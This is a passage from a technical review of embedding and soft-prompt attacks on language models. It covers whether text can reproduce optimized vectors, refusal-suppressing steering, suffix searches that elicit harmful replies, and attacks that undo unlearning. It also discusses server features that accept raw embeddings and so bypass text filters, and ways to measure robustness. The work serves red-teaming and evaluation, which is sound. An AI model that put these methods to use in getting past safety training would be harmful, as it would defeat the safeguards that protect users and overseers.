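*LangBridge* (2025) concludes the opposite, that image vectors are particularly close to related words. For instance, patches of red apples matched "red" and "Apple". The findings are compatible if those words rank highest without being close in absolute terms. A cosine of 0.1 with "Apple" can still be informative if every other word scores lower.

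In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for better matches in the activations that text produces inside the model. They ran nearly three million image captions through each language model, stored the activations at several layers, and found those closest to each image vector. An AI judge decided whether the matching words fitted the image patch. On average across 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68% of image vectors had a fitting match among these activations, compared with 32% in the embedding table. The judge agreed substantially with human raters.

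Even at the input, image vectors most resembled text activations from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also reports that the meaning in image vectors is already organized at the input, while the neighbours of text tokens there are mostly spelling variants. So text can produce vectors somewhat like these, but only after several layers of processing. Comparing an optimized embedding only with the embedding table could miss a similar resemblance to text activations from later layers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), however, prefers the input table because words read from the model's output side may reflect meaning that the language model added later.

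Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector in nine of their systems and froze all other weights, so the language models had no training on images. An AI judge still gave these systems' captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the fully developed Qwen2-VL-7B. A language model can therefore make good use of vectors unlike any in its training, provided that another component has been trained to produce the right ones.

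### Unfamiliar vectors and unusable ones

Calling an optimized embedding "out of distribution" can mean that text can't produce it, that it differs from the model's training inputs, or that the model can't interpret it. The experiments show that these properties don't always occur together.

| Input vector | Can text produce it? | Did training include similar inputs? | Can the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
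| Mixture of 96% one token and 4% another | No | Yes, the main token | Yes, much like the main token |
| "broccoli" moved 100 units from GPT-J's centroid | No | No | Yes, GPT-J still describes a vegetable |
| Random vector 1 unit from GPT-J's centroid | No | Similar only in length and position | Hardly, the definition is generic |
| Image vector in a frozen language model | No | No | Yes, once a projector has learned to produce it |
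| Activation fed back to fine-tuned GPT-2 | No | Yes | The model does well without it |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J | Yes | Hardly any | Poorly, GPT-J can't repeat it |

An embedding attack most resembles the training of an image projector, because both use gradient descent through a frozen language model to find inputs that make a desired output more likely. Random vectors aren't optimized this way, so the generic definitions GPT-J gives for them are a poor guide to what optimized vectors can do, even at the same distance from the tokens.

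## Testing whether some text has the same effect

A vector that matches no token may still have the same effect as some text. Researchers can look for such text by recording the activations the vector produces and searching for a prompt that produces the same ones. A looser test compares only the model's replies. Prompts often fail the first test but pass the second, so a claim that no text can reproduce an effect depends heavily on which test was used.

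### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Searching by activations makes sense because different prompts almost surely give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. For two prompts s and s′, let r be the activation at the last token and θ the model's weights, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h is zero. The usual operations in a transformer are real-analytic (a power series describes them near every point), so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If their last tokens differ, a network that passes on its input separates them. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability 1. Gradient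 descent preserves this, because its steps can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with none. The theorem covers full-batch and mini-batch gradient descent, but most developers train with Adam.

Among 100,000 prompts, the closest pair of last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Both distances are far above the 10⁻⁶ threshold for a collision, but it is hard to tell whether 0.62 is small without knowing the typical distance between two prompts' activations.

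The same paper gives an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. Each activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so SipIt can search from left to right. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a prompt of T tokens needs at most T × V trials, whereas trying every possible prompt would take V^T. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order, without gradients to suggest candidates, took about 65 minutes.

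SipIt also tolerates some error in the observed activation. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that two different tokens would give at a position. If the error is smaller than Δ/2, the true token's activation is still the nearest, for the same reason that an embedding with a small enough perturbation rounds back to its own token.

### Steered activations

Steering adds an error of its own to every activation, usually a large one. Mishra and colleagues write the steered activation at position i as

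r̃_i = F(r̃_<i, s_i) + λv

where F computes an activation from the current token and the earlier steered activations, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. They prove three results, each of which holds with probability 1 over the model's random initial weights:

- If v is random, no steered activation equals any activation that a prompt produces, at any position.
- The same holds if v is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. This is how researchers usually obtain steering vectors.
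- If someone chooses v to force a match with another prompt at one position, the activations differ again at the next.

The proofs replace one of the natural activations in h with a steered one. A steering vector computed from the model's activations is also an analytic function of the weights, so it is again enough to construct one set of weights for which the two activations differ. This argument is unnecessary for a random v at the first position, because there are only V natural activations there, one for each token, and adding v almost surely gives an activation that matches none of them.

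For the second result, Mishra and colleagues assume that the prompts in each set vary in length and that no position has the same token in all of them. Chat templates violate the second assumption because they wrap every request in the same special tokens. The proof probably still holds, because shared tokens tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

The experiments used three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. One steering vector suppressed refusal and another gave the models an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time with steered activations.

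This failure shows that no prompt of any length can pass the strict test of matching the steered activations position by position, because the first activation depends only on the first token and the search tried every token. It does not rule out a prompt that makes the model reply exactly as it does under steering.

The nearest tokens mostly reproduce the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steered activations stay close to natural ones. But optimized embeddings can move very far and still be nearest to where they started, and the same could equally be true of steered activations.

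The many-shot experiment, which put examples of answered harmful requests in front of a new request, allowed longer prompts. In the Llama model, more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones even as the model stopped refusing. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

Total distance is a crude measure of whether text has the same effect as steering. Suppose steering moves an activation 3 units along a direction that controls refusal, and the examples move it the same 3 units plus 10 units perpendicular to that direction, because the context is different. The distance to the steered activation grows from 3 to 10, even though the two activations now match exactly along the refusal direction. Measuring only the movement along the steering vector would show whether this happened.

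In a smaller experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but the activations at those positions still didn't match the steered ones. This shows that a model can produce the same words from different internal states. Copying wouldn't help an attacker, though, because the reply was already in the prompt.

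### What carries over to optimized inputs

The theorems are about vectors added to activations, whereas an embedding attack changes the input, but part of the argument still applies. Nikolaou and colleagues show that activations are analytic in the input embeddings as well as in the weights. So for a fixed model, unless its weights are unusual, free vectors drawn from a continuous distribution will almost surely give activations that no prompt gives.

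Optimized vectors are not random, though. If the objective is to match the activations of a particular prompt, optimization would move the vectors toward an exact match. With an ordinary attack objective, there is no reason to expect an exact match. For plain gradient descent, a proof like the one for steering vectors looks possible, because the optimized vectors are then an analytic function of the weights. The signed steps that Schwinn and colleagues used would need a separate argument, because the sign function is discontinuous.

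Mishra and colleagues note that their claim "does not extend" to soft tokens as a way of reproducing steered activations. The reason becomes clear from Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, who prove that free input vectors can produce any final activations whatsoever in the usual transformer design. Each part of the network computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is layer normalization. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalization limits the length of its output, so f(LN(x)) never exceeds some length M. The right-hand side therefore maps a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the required x. Repeating this backwards through the layers gives a suitable input.

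As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input embeddings that made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained. They stress that the theorem does not apply to text. It also requires control of the vector at every position, while many attacks add only a few vectors to a fixed request. Mishra and colleagues tried placing between 1 and 15 free vectors in front of a request and could not reproduce the steered reply.

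So free vectors at every position can match a steered state exactly, while text almost surely can't. Neither result measures how close text can come. The steering theorems hold even for a strength λ of one billionth, which would leave the model's replies practically unchanged. The original prompt would then be an almost perfect substitute for steering, but the theorem would still exclude it because the match isn't exact. Mishra and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't establish their claim that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt".

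They leave open the effects of finite precision, which undermine the exact result for long prompts. At 16 bits per number, a single activation in Llama-3.2-1B has fewer possible values than there are prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a last-token activation. Nobody knows which ones, but counting prompts can no longer rule out that one of them produces a given steered activation at one position. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights stored in 4 or 8 bits, and SipIt failed on steered activations in a 4-bit Llama model too, but those tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts.

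### Reproducing a steering vector with text

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searched for approximate matches directly. The method adds a steering vector at four layers, but only at the special tokens that the chat template places between the user's text and the reply. It records the resulting activations t and looks for a suffix s to the request x that minimises

L(s) = Σ ‖a(x ‖ s) − t‖²

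where a is the activation without steering and the sum runs over the four layers and the special tokens. These tokens come after the suffix, so the suffix can influence them. The search over text uses GCG, and a comparison run replaces the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors.

The table shows how often the models answered in German, on 30 English prompts with a separate suffix for each.

| Input added to the prompt | Steering strength | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
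|---|---|---|---|
| 20 free vectors | 1 | 97% | 93% |
| 20 tokens | 1 | 53% | 80% |
| 20 free vectors | 2 | 93% | 70% |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 87% | 97% |

At strength 1, free vectors did clearly better than tokens. At strength 2, tokens did nearly as well as free vectors in Gemma and much better in Qwen, where the free vectors often produced empty replies. The free vectors matched the target activations more closely throughout, so a closer match did not always give better behaviour. Adding the steering vector itself at strength 2 gave German on only 90% of prompts in Gemma.

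Much of the gap at strength 1 probably comes from the search. Running Gemma at 32 bits per number raised its success with tokens from 53% to 70%, though that increase is within the variation between random seeds. Rounding the free vectors to their nearest tokens never produced German.

A single suffix also worked across many prompts. On Gemma, a suffix optimized on 20 prompts produced German output on 73% of 30 new prompts. This rose to 97% when a larger model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, which then continued from the rewritten version.

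The target in these experiments is easier to imitate than the one in Mishra and colleagues' theorems, where steering acts at every position. A suffix can't change the activations of the request in front of it, but a prefix can, so the thesis also reports a test with a target that included the request's own positions. At strength 2, this prefix produced German on 33% of prompts, compared with 60% for a prefix that had to match only the special tokens.

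Refusal was harder to reproduce. The next table shows results for Gemma on 22 harmful requests, scored in two ways. One checks whether the reply avoids a list of refusal phrases, and the other uses a classifier to check whether the reply is harmful.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the special tokens | 18 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Separate suffix for each request | 20 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
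| One suffix for all the requests | 21 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Ordinary GCG, aimed at a compliant opening | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

By the stricter score, one shared suffix did nearly as well as the steering vector it imitated. Text therefore reproduced most of the vector's effect in this model, although the samples are small and the vector was not very effective. On Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary GCG beat the separate suffixes, 11 to 9, so imitating activations isn't always the best way to find text with the same effect.

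### Recovering facts that editors removed

Another comparison of vectors and text comes from model editing, which changes a few weights to replace one fact with another. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tried to recover the original facts without changing the weights again. They trained a prefix of 16 free vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so the prefix could not simply store the test answers. A fact counted as recovered if the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's.

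Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the free vectors recovered 80% of the facts and a text prefix recovered 49%. The search for text accepted only token sequences that stay the same after decoding and re-tokenizing, so a user could type the result into an ordinary interface.

On models edited with MEMIT, the text prefix recovered 46% to 50% of the facts, slightly less than the 54% to 58% recovered with a single free vector. Two free vectors recovered 70% to 73%. These results don't measure what the best text could do, because the text search used GCG and a simpler objective, without the terms that train the free vectors to imitate the original model's predictions and avoid affecting unrelated text.

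The prefix may also do something more general than undo edits. In unedited models, the free vectors raised the share of factual questions answered correctly from 36% to 55%, according to an AI judge. The share of replies that began with the expected answer rose more, from 21% to 51%. The prefix may therefore work partly by making a model state the fact immediately, which an ordinary instruction might also do.

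Inside the edited models, the free vectors reduced the measured contribution of the MEMIT edit by 64% to 87%. The reduction was about the same for facts that came back and facts that did not, so it can't fully explain why some came back. Baser and colleagues say their analysis does not establish a cause.

### Different texts with the same function

A text that reproduces an effect may look nothing like a sensible instruction. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from ordinary prompts and searched for unreadable ones with the same function. For a prompt p*, they sampled 100 replies d from the model and used GCG to find another prompt p that made those replies as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

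KL = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two prompts give the same distribution of replies.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string that contains the words "of stars" and has a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same replies, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. If these are natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's. Most people would accept GPT-4's question as nearly the same request, so a test that requires the same distribution over whole replies can reject a good paraphrase and rank gibberish above it.

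On 100 prompts for Vicuna 7B, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. The strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged the replies and gave the top rating to 71 of 100 from Vicuna, 75 from Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Some of this transfer is unsurprising, because the examples often keep the key words of the original prompt.

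It is less clear how much the other tokens matter. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with an "unknown" marker and found that this usually changed the model's behaviour more in optimized prompts than in natural ones. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) instead found several filler tokens that had no effect on the output. Inserting an odd marker may disrupt the model in ways that removing a token does not.

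*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) compared how optimized and natural prompts are processed inside 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. The optimized prompts used rarer tokens. Although the two kinds of prompt produced similar outputs, simple classifiers that used only a few coordinates of the last token's activation distinguished them with high accuracy in most layers.

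The last token itself could explain some of this. In the examples from one model, natural prompts end in a full stop or comma, while optimized ones end in unusual clusters of punctuation. Oddly, the same classifiers could barely distinguish natural prompts from random ones.

A second measurement doesn't depend on classifiers. Melamed, McCabe and Huang converted the last token's activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for each pair of prompts. In chat models, the two predictions were similar in the early layers, less similar in the middle layers, and sharply more similar again in the last few. Comparing activations from the middle of the network would therefore have made the prompts look quite different, even though the model's final predictions for them were similar.

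If two texts can have the same function but clearly different activations, then a difference between a text's activations and those of an embedding attack is weak evidence that the text does not reproduce the attack's effect.

### A model that resists one text attack

The best evidence that an internal attack can succeed where a text attack fails comes from Mishra and colleagues' experiments on a hardened version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its developers had used latent adversarial training, in which the attacker perturbs the model's activations during training. Forcing the model's reply to begin with "Here" succeeded on 0.0% of the harmful requests, while steering succeeded on 91.0%.

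Not every user can start the model's reply for it, because many chat interfaces accept text only in the user's turn. This attack is also fixed, so it doesn't adapt to the model. The comparison doesn't include GCG, many-shot prompts or persuasive rewriting, which might work better against the hardened model.

The scoring may overstate steering's success, because Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In the thesis on steering vectors, this kind of scoring found 18 successes out of 22 when Gemma was steered, but the classifier found only 11 harmful replies. If the hardened model behaves similarly, steering produced harmful answers at a rate below 0.910, though still far above 0.000.

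### What a failed search shows

A failed search, like failed rounding, is weak evidence that no suitable text exists. Several of these experiments let us check how often a search misses a text that exists.

In the refusal experiment on Gemma, searching for a separate suffix for each request produced 6 harmful replies, while one shared suffix produced 10. If both runs used the same 22 requests, the per-request search failed to find a suffix that works for at least four of them. Doubling the per-request search from 250 to 500 steps raised the number of harmful replies from 6 to 7 on Gemma and from 9 to 12 on Qwen.

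Nikolaou and colleagues also tested Wen and colleagues' method on recovering prompts from activations. It recovered none of them, while SipIt recovered them all. The method was designed to find prompts with a similar effect, so exact recovery is a harsh test, but anyone who relied on this method alone might have concluded that no matching text existed.

The search for unreadable twins is a fairer check, because any text with a similar effect counts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang ran it on 1,200 prompts for each open model and kept results with a divergence of at most 10. The original prompt has zero divergence from itself, so a suitable text always existed. The search found one for 1,156 prompts (96%) with the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but for only 532 (44%) with the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

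Rates like these show how much a failure should change one's mind. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a suitable text exists, and q the probability that the search finds one if it does. After a failure, the probability that a suitable text exists is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If we start with a 50% probability that some text has the same effect, and our search method finds such text 44% of the time when it exists, a failed search lowers that probability to 36%. If the method finds it 96% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability to 4%.

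Anyone who reports that no text reproduces an embedding attack could estimate q the same way, by running the search on effects produced by known prompts. The estimate would probably be too high for the attack itself, because known prompts are usually ordinary requests, while a text that imitates an optimized vector may be longer, stranger and harder to find.

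## Judging what an embedding attack says about a deployed model

An attacker who can send embeddings directly to a model doesn't need text that reproduces an embedding attack. If the attack gets harmful replies to 90% of requests, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can get the same result. Someone who can only type into a chat window can't send embeddings, so the 90% rate is little evidence of what they can do until somebody finds text with a similar effect.

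### Who can supply the vectors

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can feed it any vectors, so it doesn't matter to them whether text could do the same. They can also change the weights. Schwinn and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals for 88.8% of harmful requests with 50 iterations of fine-tuning. A single set of unconstrained vectors, shared by all requests, did as well after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory. The vector attack therefore needs fewer resources, but blocking it would not protect an open model, because attackers could still fine-tune it.

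Retrieval systems find documents relevant to a question and pass them to the model. In most of these systems, vectors only determine which documents the search finds, and the model reads those documents as text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) studies attackers who tamper with the stored vectors of such a system. These attackers can get the model to read a passage of their choice, but the model still receives that passage as tokens.

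Other systems insert vectors directly, which Fort singled out as a practical danger. The design in *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compresses documents into vectors that replace the embeddings of placeholder tokens. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) computes the vectors once per document and stores them. The operator, or an intruder who can write to that store, can supply any vector. Someone who can only contribute a document is limited to vectors the compressor produces, so they can reproduce an embedding attack only if some document has the same effect once compressed.

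Compression can also weaken a model's safety training without an attack. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) encoded entire user requests as compressed vectors and found that chat models refused less often.

Some software for running open models on a server accepts embeddings from users. vLLM does so if the operator starts it with a particular flag. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, clients can then send embeddings alone or mix them with text in chat messages. The page tells operators to enable this only for trusted users, but the reason it gives is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. vLLM's *Security* page describes a cap on the memory a client's embeddings may take up, which is 2 GiB by default, enough for about 262,000 vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers. The cap does not restrict how far the embeddings lie from real tokens. The same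 page warns that vLLM's API key leaves some endpoints unprotected, including one that runs the same inference functions as the protected ones, so an operator who relies on the key alone may be giving access to more people than intended.

SGLang, a similar program, accepts embeddings in place of text or token numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, NVIDIA's packaged servers support the feature only when they run vLLM, and it also has to be turned on with a flag. NVIDIA's setup includes a proxy that converts text into embeddings, so users who can reach only the proxy still send text. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends the feature for vectors from a retrieval pipeline or an image encoder.

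A server that accepts embeddings usually returns only text, not gradients, so an attacker would optimize the vectors on a private copy of the same open model and then send them. This would let the attacker target someone else's deployment, with its system prompt, private data and tools. A filter that screens prompt text could not check the vectors.

Images and sound are the most common route, but a more restricted one. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) points out that in many vision-language models the encoder's output enters the language model as a soft prompt. But the attacker chooses only the pixels, and the encoder determines which vectors they can produce. Requiring the picture to look normal narrows the choice further. Sound works the same way, with an audio encoder. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) used soft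 prompts to test whether an effect was possible at all, and then images, because nobody can deliver a soft prompt through a web page. SGLang also accepts precomputed image embeddings, which skip the encoder and its limits.

| What the attacker can do | Attainable input vectors | What an evaluator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the weights | Any | The embedding attack works |
| Change stored document vectors | Any, at the document's positions | The attack works from those positions |
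| Submit a document for compression | Outputs of the compressor | Some document has nearly the same effect |
| Send embeddings to a server | Any | The attack works on the served model, including its system prompt |
| Submit an image or recording | Outputs of the encoder | Some image or recording has nearly the same effect |
| Send text | Token embeddings, in an order that text produces | Some text has nearly the same effect |

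None of these cases requires text to reproduce the vectors exactly. For text-only access, the standard is functional realizability. The theorems on steered activations concern exact matches, so they don't establish whether an attack meets that standard.

### Predicting text attacks from embedding attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a typical evaluation for text-only access. Its attacker submits a single text prompt, sees the reply, and knows nothing about the weights. An embedding attack falls outside those rules but could still be useful if its success predicted that of text attacks, which take far longer to run.

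Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested this on 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For each of 300 harmful requests, they ran six text attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreak templates. The attacks produced 727 prompts per request, or more than 7 million attempts across all models. A request counted as broken if any of its prompts drew a reply that two classifiers both labeled harmful.

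They then compared each model's result with three proxies that take little compute: sending the harmful request unchanged (direct prompting), writing the first words of a compliant reply for the model (prefilling), and an embedding attack.

| Method | Time per request | Rank correlation with the text attacks, across model families |
|---|---|---|
| Six text attacks | 1,731 seconds | – |
| Direct prompting | about 1 second | 0.94 |
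| Prefilling | about 1 second | 0.79 |
| Embedding attack | about 5 seconds | 0.90 |

Beyer and colleagues don't say explicitly which proxy each of the two lower correlations belongs to. The table lists 0.79 for prefilling because they conclude that prefilling is generally the weakest of the three proxies.

The abstract reports a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 for direct prompting and embedding attacks together, using a thousandth of the compute that text attacks need. The linear correlation must come from the embedding attack, since direct prompting had a low one. The rank correlation comes from direct prompting, and the embedding attack alone uses about 1/350 of the text attacks' compute.

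A rank correlation measures only whether two methods put the models in the same order, while a linear correlation measures how well a straight line relates their success rates. Direct prompting has a high rank correlation with the text attacks but a low linear one. It succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests except on models where the text attacks almost always succeeded, so it gives little indication of how vulnerable a moderately robust model is to those attacks. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, its linear correlation was only 0.62, lower than that of either other proxy.

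Direct prompting also needs many requests. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test of 50 requests has a 60% chance of finding no successes, compared with 5% for a test of 300. The embedding attack ranked models better than direct prompting below about 50 requests, and worse above that. The order also held within model families and across successive stages of one model that Beyer and colleagues trained to resist attacks. They caution that larger models and other text attacks might give different results.

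So the embedding attack predicts text attacks fairly well, but typing in the request, which requires no access to the model's internals, ranked the models at least as well.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a second test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions during each training run, and added one model that another team had released. They then attacked each of the 65 versions with five text attacks and six that tamper with the model's internals. The more an embedding attack raised a version's score on a biology test, the more the best text attack tended to raise it. The 65 versions are not independent cases, because those saved from the same training run resemble each other. The correlations were weaker for private text attacks from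 the UK AI Security Institute, and the clearest were for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. The researchers found no reliable correlation with the five text attacks on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, which they attributed to the small number of models.

### Why a good ranking is not an estimate of risk

An attack that no text can reproduce may still rank models correctly if the same property of a model resists both kinds of attack. Suppose models differ mainly in how strongly training has suppressed harmful replies. Free vectors can overcome more suppression than text can, but each method will succeed more often on the model with less of it. Here are three invented models:

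| Model | Embedding attack | Text attacks, if text is weak | Text attacks, if text is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 20% | 90% |

Both text columns have a perfect rank correlation with the embedding attack. Someone choosing between the models would pick A under either column, but someone deciding whether B is safe to release needs to know whether text attacks succeed on 5% of requests or 70%. A line fitted to other models could give an estimate of that rate, but only for models and text attacks similar to those in the fit.

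An embedding attack can even rank models in the wrong order when a defence works against text but not against vectors. As described earlier, continuous adversarial training made text attacks much less successful, but an unlimited embedding attack still reached zero loss. This doesn't always spoil the ranking, since Beyer and colleagues included several models trained this way and still found good correlations.

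Success rates also depend on how attacks are scored. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's reply repeatedly during optimization and counted a request as broken if any reply complied. Attacks on single requests then succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on every model, so this measure barely distinguishes the models. They also note that such evaluations usually don't check whether the model's answer is correct, and a wrong answer to a dangerous question does less harm. Real risk also depends on how many people try the attack and what other safeguards they meet.

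### Worst case or separate access levels

Schwinn and colleagues recommend embedding attacks as a way of probing a model, and they put no limit on the vectors because they want to know the worst it can do. They tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, which answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books, compared with 34.5% before that training. Embedding attacks raised this to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any attempt was right. Sampling 100 answers per question at a high temperature, without adversarial vectors, gave 27.8%. In this case the attacks revealed knowledge that a patient user could have extracted with ordinary prompts, though repeated attempts also allow lucky guesses.

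Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns the idea into a measurement. The "conditional distance" of a behaviour is the smallest number of free vectors that brings it about:

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

L(n) is the loss with n trained vectors, and T is a chosen threshold. This distance is a count of vectors and does not measure drift. When no threshold is obvious, Nordby looks for the point where adding vectors stops helping. In Pythia-70M, four vectors got the model to repeat a one-token string almost perfectly, while its chess move predictions kept improving up to about 512 vectors. As a control, Nordby trained vectors for ordinary text prediction, which the model had already learned, and they did not improve its performance on its original training data.

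Nordby argues that a model can't hide its abilities from gradient descent as it might from a person typing questions. The method also gives little help to attackers, since it produces vectors that most deployed models don't accept. But the optimizer can fail to find good vectors. On a pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16 in Pythia-410M, probably because training stopped too early. Needing only a few vectors also doesn't prove that the model had already learned the behaviour. In the coin-flip experiments described earlier, a few free vectors made even an untrained transformer predict well. And a falling loss need not mean a useful ability, since the best model in the chess experiment still struggled to produce legal moves.

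The other view is that evaluators should state what each attacker can do and keep the results separate. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, the constraints on the input and the computation required. They argue that unconstrained attackers can usually get past any defence, so unconstrained attacks are better as sanity checks than as realistic threats. Leo Schwinn is the first author of both papers, so the two views do not come from opposing groups.

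Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that text attacks make models look safer than they are. The position paper itself says that automated attacks still do worse than human jailbreakers. Che and colleagues add that nobody can search all possible prompts, and compare their approach to designing a building for several times its expected load. One of their models scored 26% on the biology test after unlearning, barely above chance. The best text attack raised this to only 28%, which would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

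Those who want separate results can answer that the 66% doesn't measure what a text user could get, and that an overestimate can mislead as badly as an underestimate. An embedding attack also isn't a guaranteed upper bound, because the optimizer may miss the best vectors and a user can type a longer text. Che and colleagues' evidence for a cautious estimate comes from fine-tuning, which matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of 65 models and the private attacks on 60 of 65.

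It makes sense to run the stronger embedding attacks even on a text-only model, because they can expose abilities that text attacks missed and because weights can leak. But their success rates belong in a separate column from those of text attacks, because only the text attack rates describe what text users have been shown to achieve.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company plans to offer an open-weight chat model through a text-only service and asks auditors to test it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each token embedding has 4,096 dimensions and a length of about 1.0. The embeddings of two random tokens are 1.4 apart, and a typical token's nearest neighbour is 0.9 away.

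For each of 200 harmful requests, the auditors append 20 free vectors that start as exclamation marks, and optimize them in signed steps of 0.001. The attack typically first succeeds at step 40. By then a typical vector has a norm ratio of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6 with its start, so it has moved

√(1 + 1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.6) = 1.20

In 40 steps, each vector could have moved at most 40 × 0.001 × √4,096 = 2.56, and steps with random signs would have moved it about 0.40. For 18 of the 20 vectors, the exclamation mark is still the nearest token, at a distance of 1.20. This is about three times the random-sign distance, so the gradient pointed in a fairly consistent direction. The vectors clearly no longer match any entry in the embedding table. But a control moved equally far in a random direction ends up at the same distance, so we can't use the distance to judge whether text could replace the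 vectors.

Rounding the vectors to tokens restores most of the exclamation marks and most of the original refusals. The loss on the target reply is 0.1 per token with the vectors and 2.4 after rounding. A text search then finds prompts with an average loss of 0.7. So at least 1.7 of the 2.3 increase from rounding came from choosing poor tokens, and at most 0.6 came from being limited to text.

The auditors also check how often their search misses. They take effects produced by known prompts and find that the search recovers a text with nearly the same effect 60% of the time. Their report would state:

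| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Access assumed | Text only, by attackers who can study the public weights |
| Norm ratio and cosine with the start | 1.5 and 0.6 |
| Nearest-token distance | 1.20 (usual distance between neighbours 0.9, random control 1.20) |
| Loss with vectors, after rounding, with best text | 0.1, 2.4, 0.7 |
| Harmful replies to the plain request | 4 of 200 |
| Harmful replies with vectors | 184 of 200 |
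| Harmful replies after rounding | 4 of 200 |
| Harmful replies with the best text attack found | 46 of 200 |
| Recovery rate of the text search | 60% |

For the text-only service, the auditors showed that 46 of the requests (23%) are exploitable. If the search finds working jailbreaks as often as it recovers known prompts, which is 60% of the time, the true number is about 46 / 0.6 ≈ 77 requests, or 38%. It is probably higher, since jailbreaks tend to be harder to find than ordinary prompts. The 92% achieved with vectors is a good reason to keep searching for text, but it is not an estimate for this service.

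For people who download the weights, the relevant figure is 92%, which is a minimum because they can also fine-tune the model. If the company adds image input, neither percentage applies, and the auditors would need to attack through the image encoder. If the company lets customers send embeddings, 92% becomes the starting estimate for the service too, and the auditors should rerun the attack with the service's system prompt.
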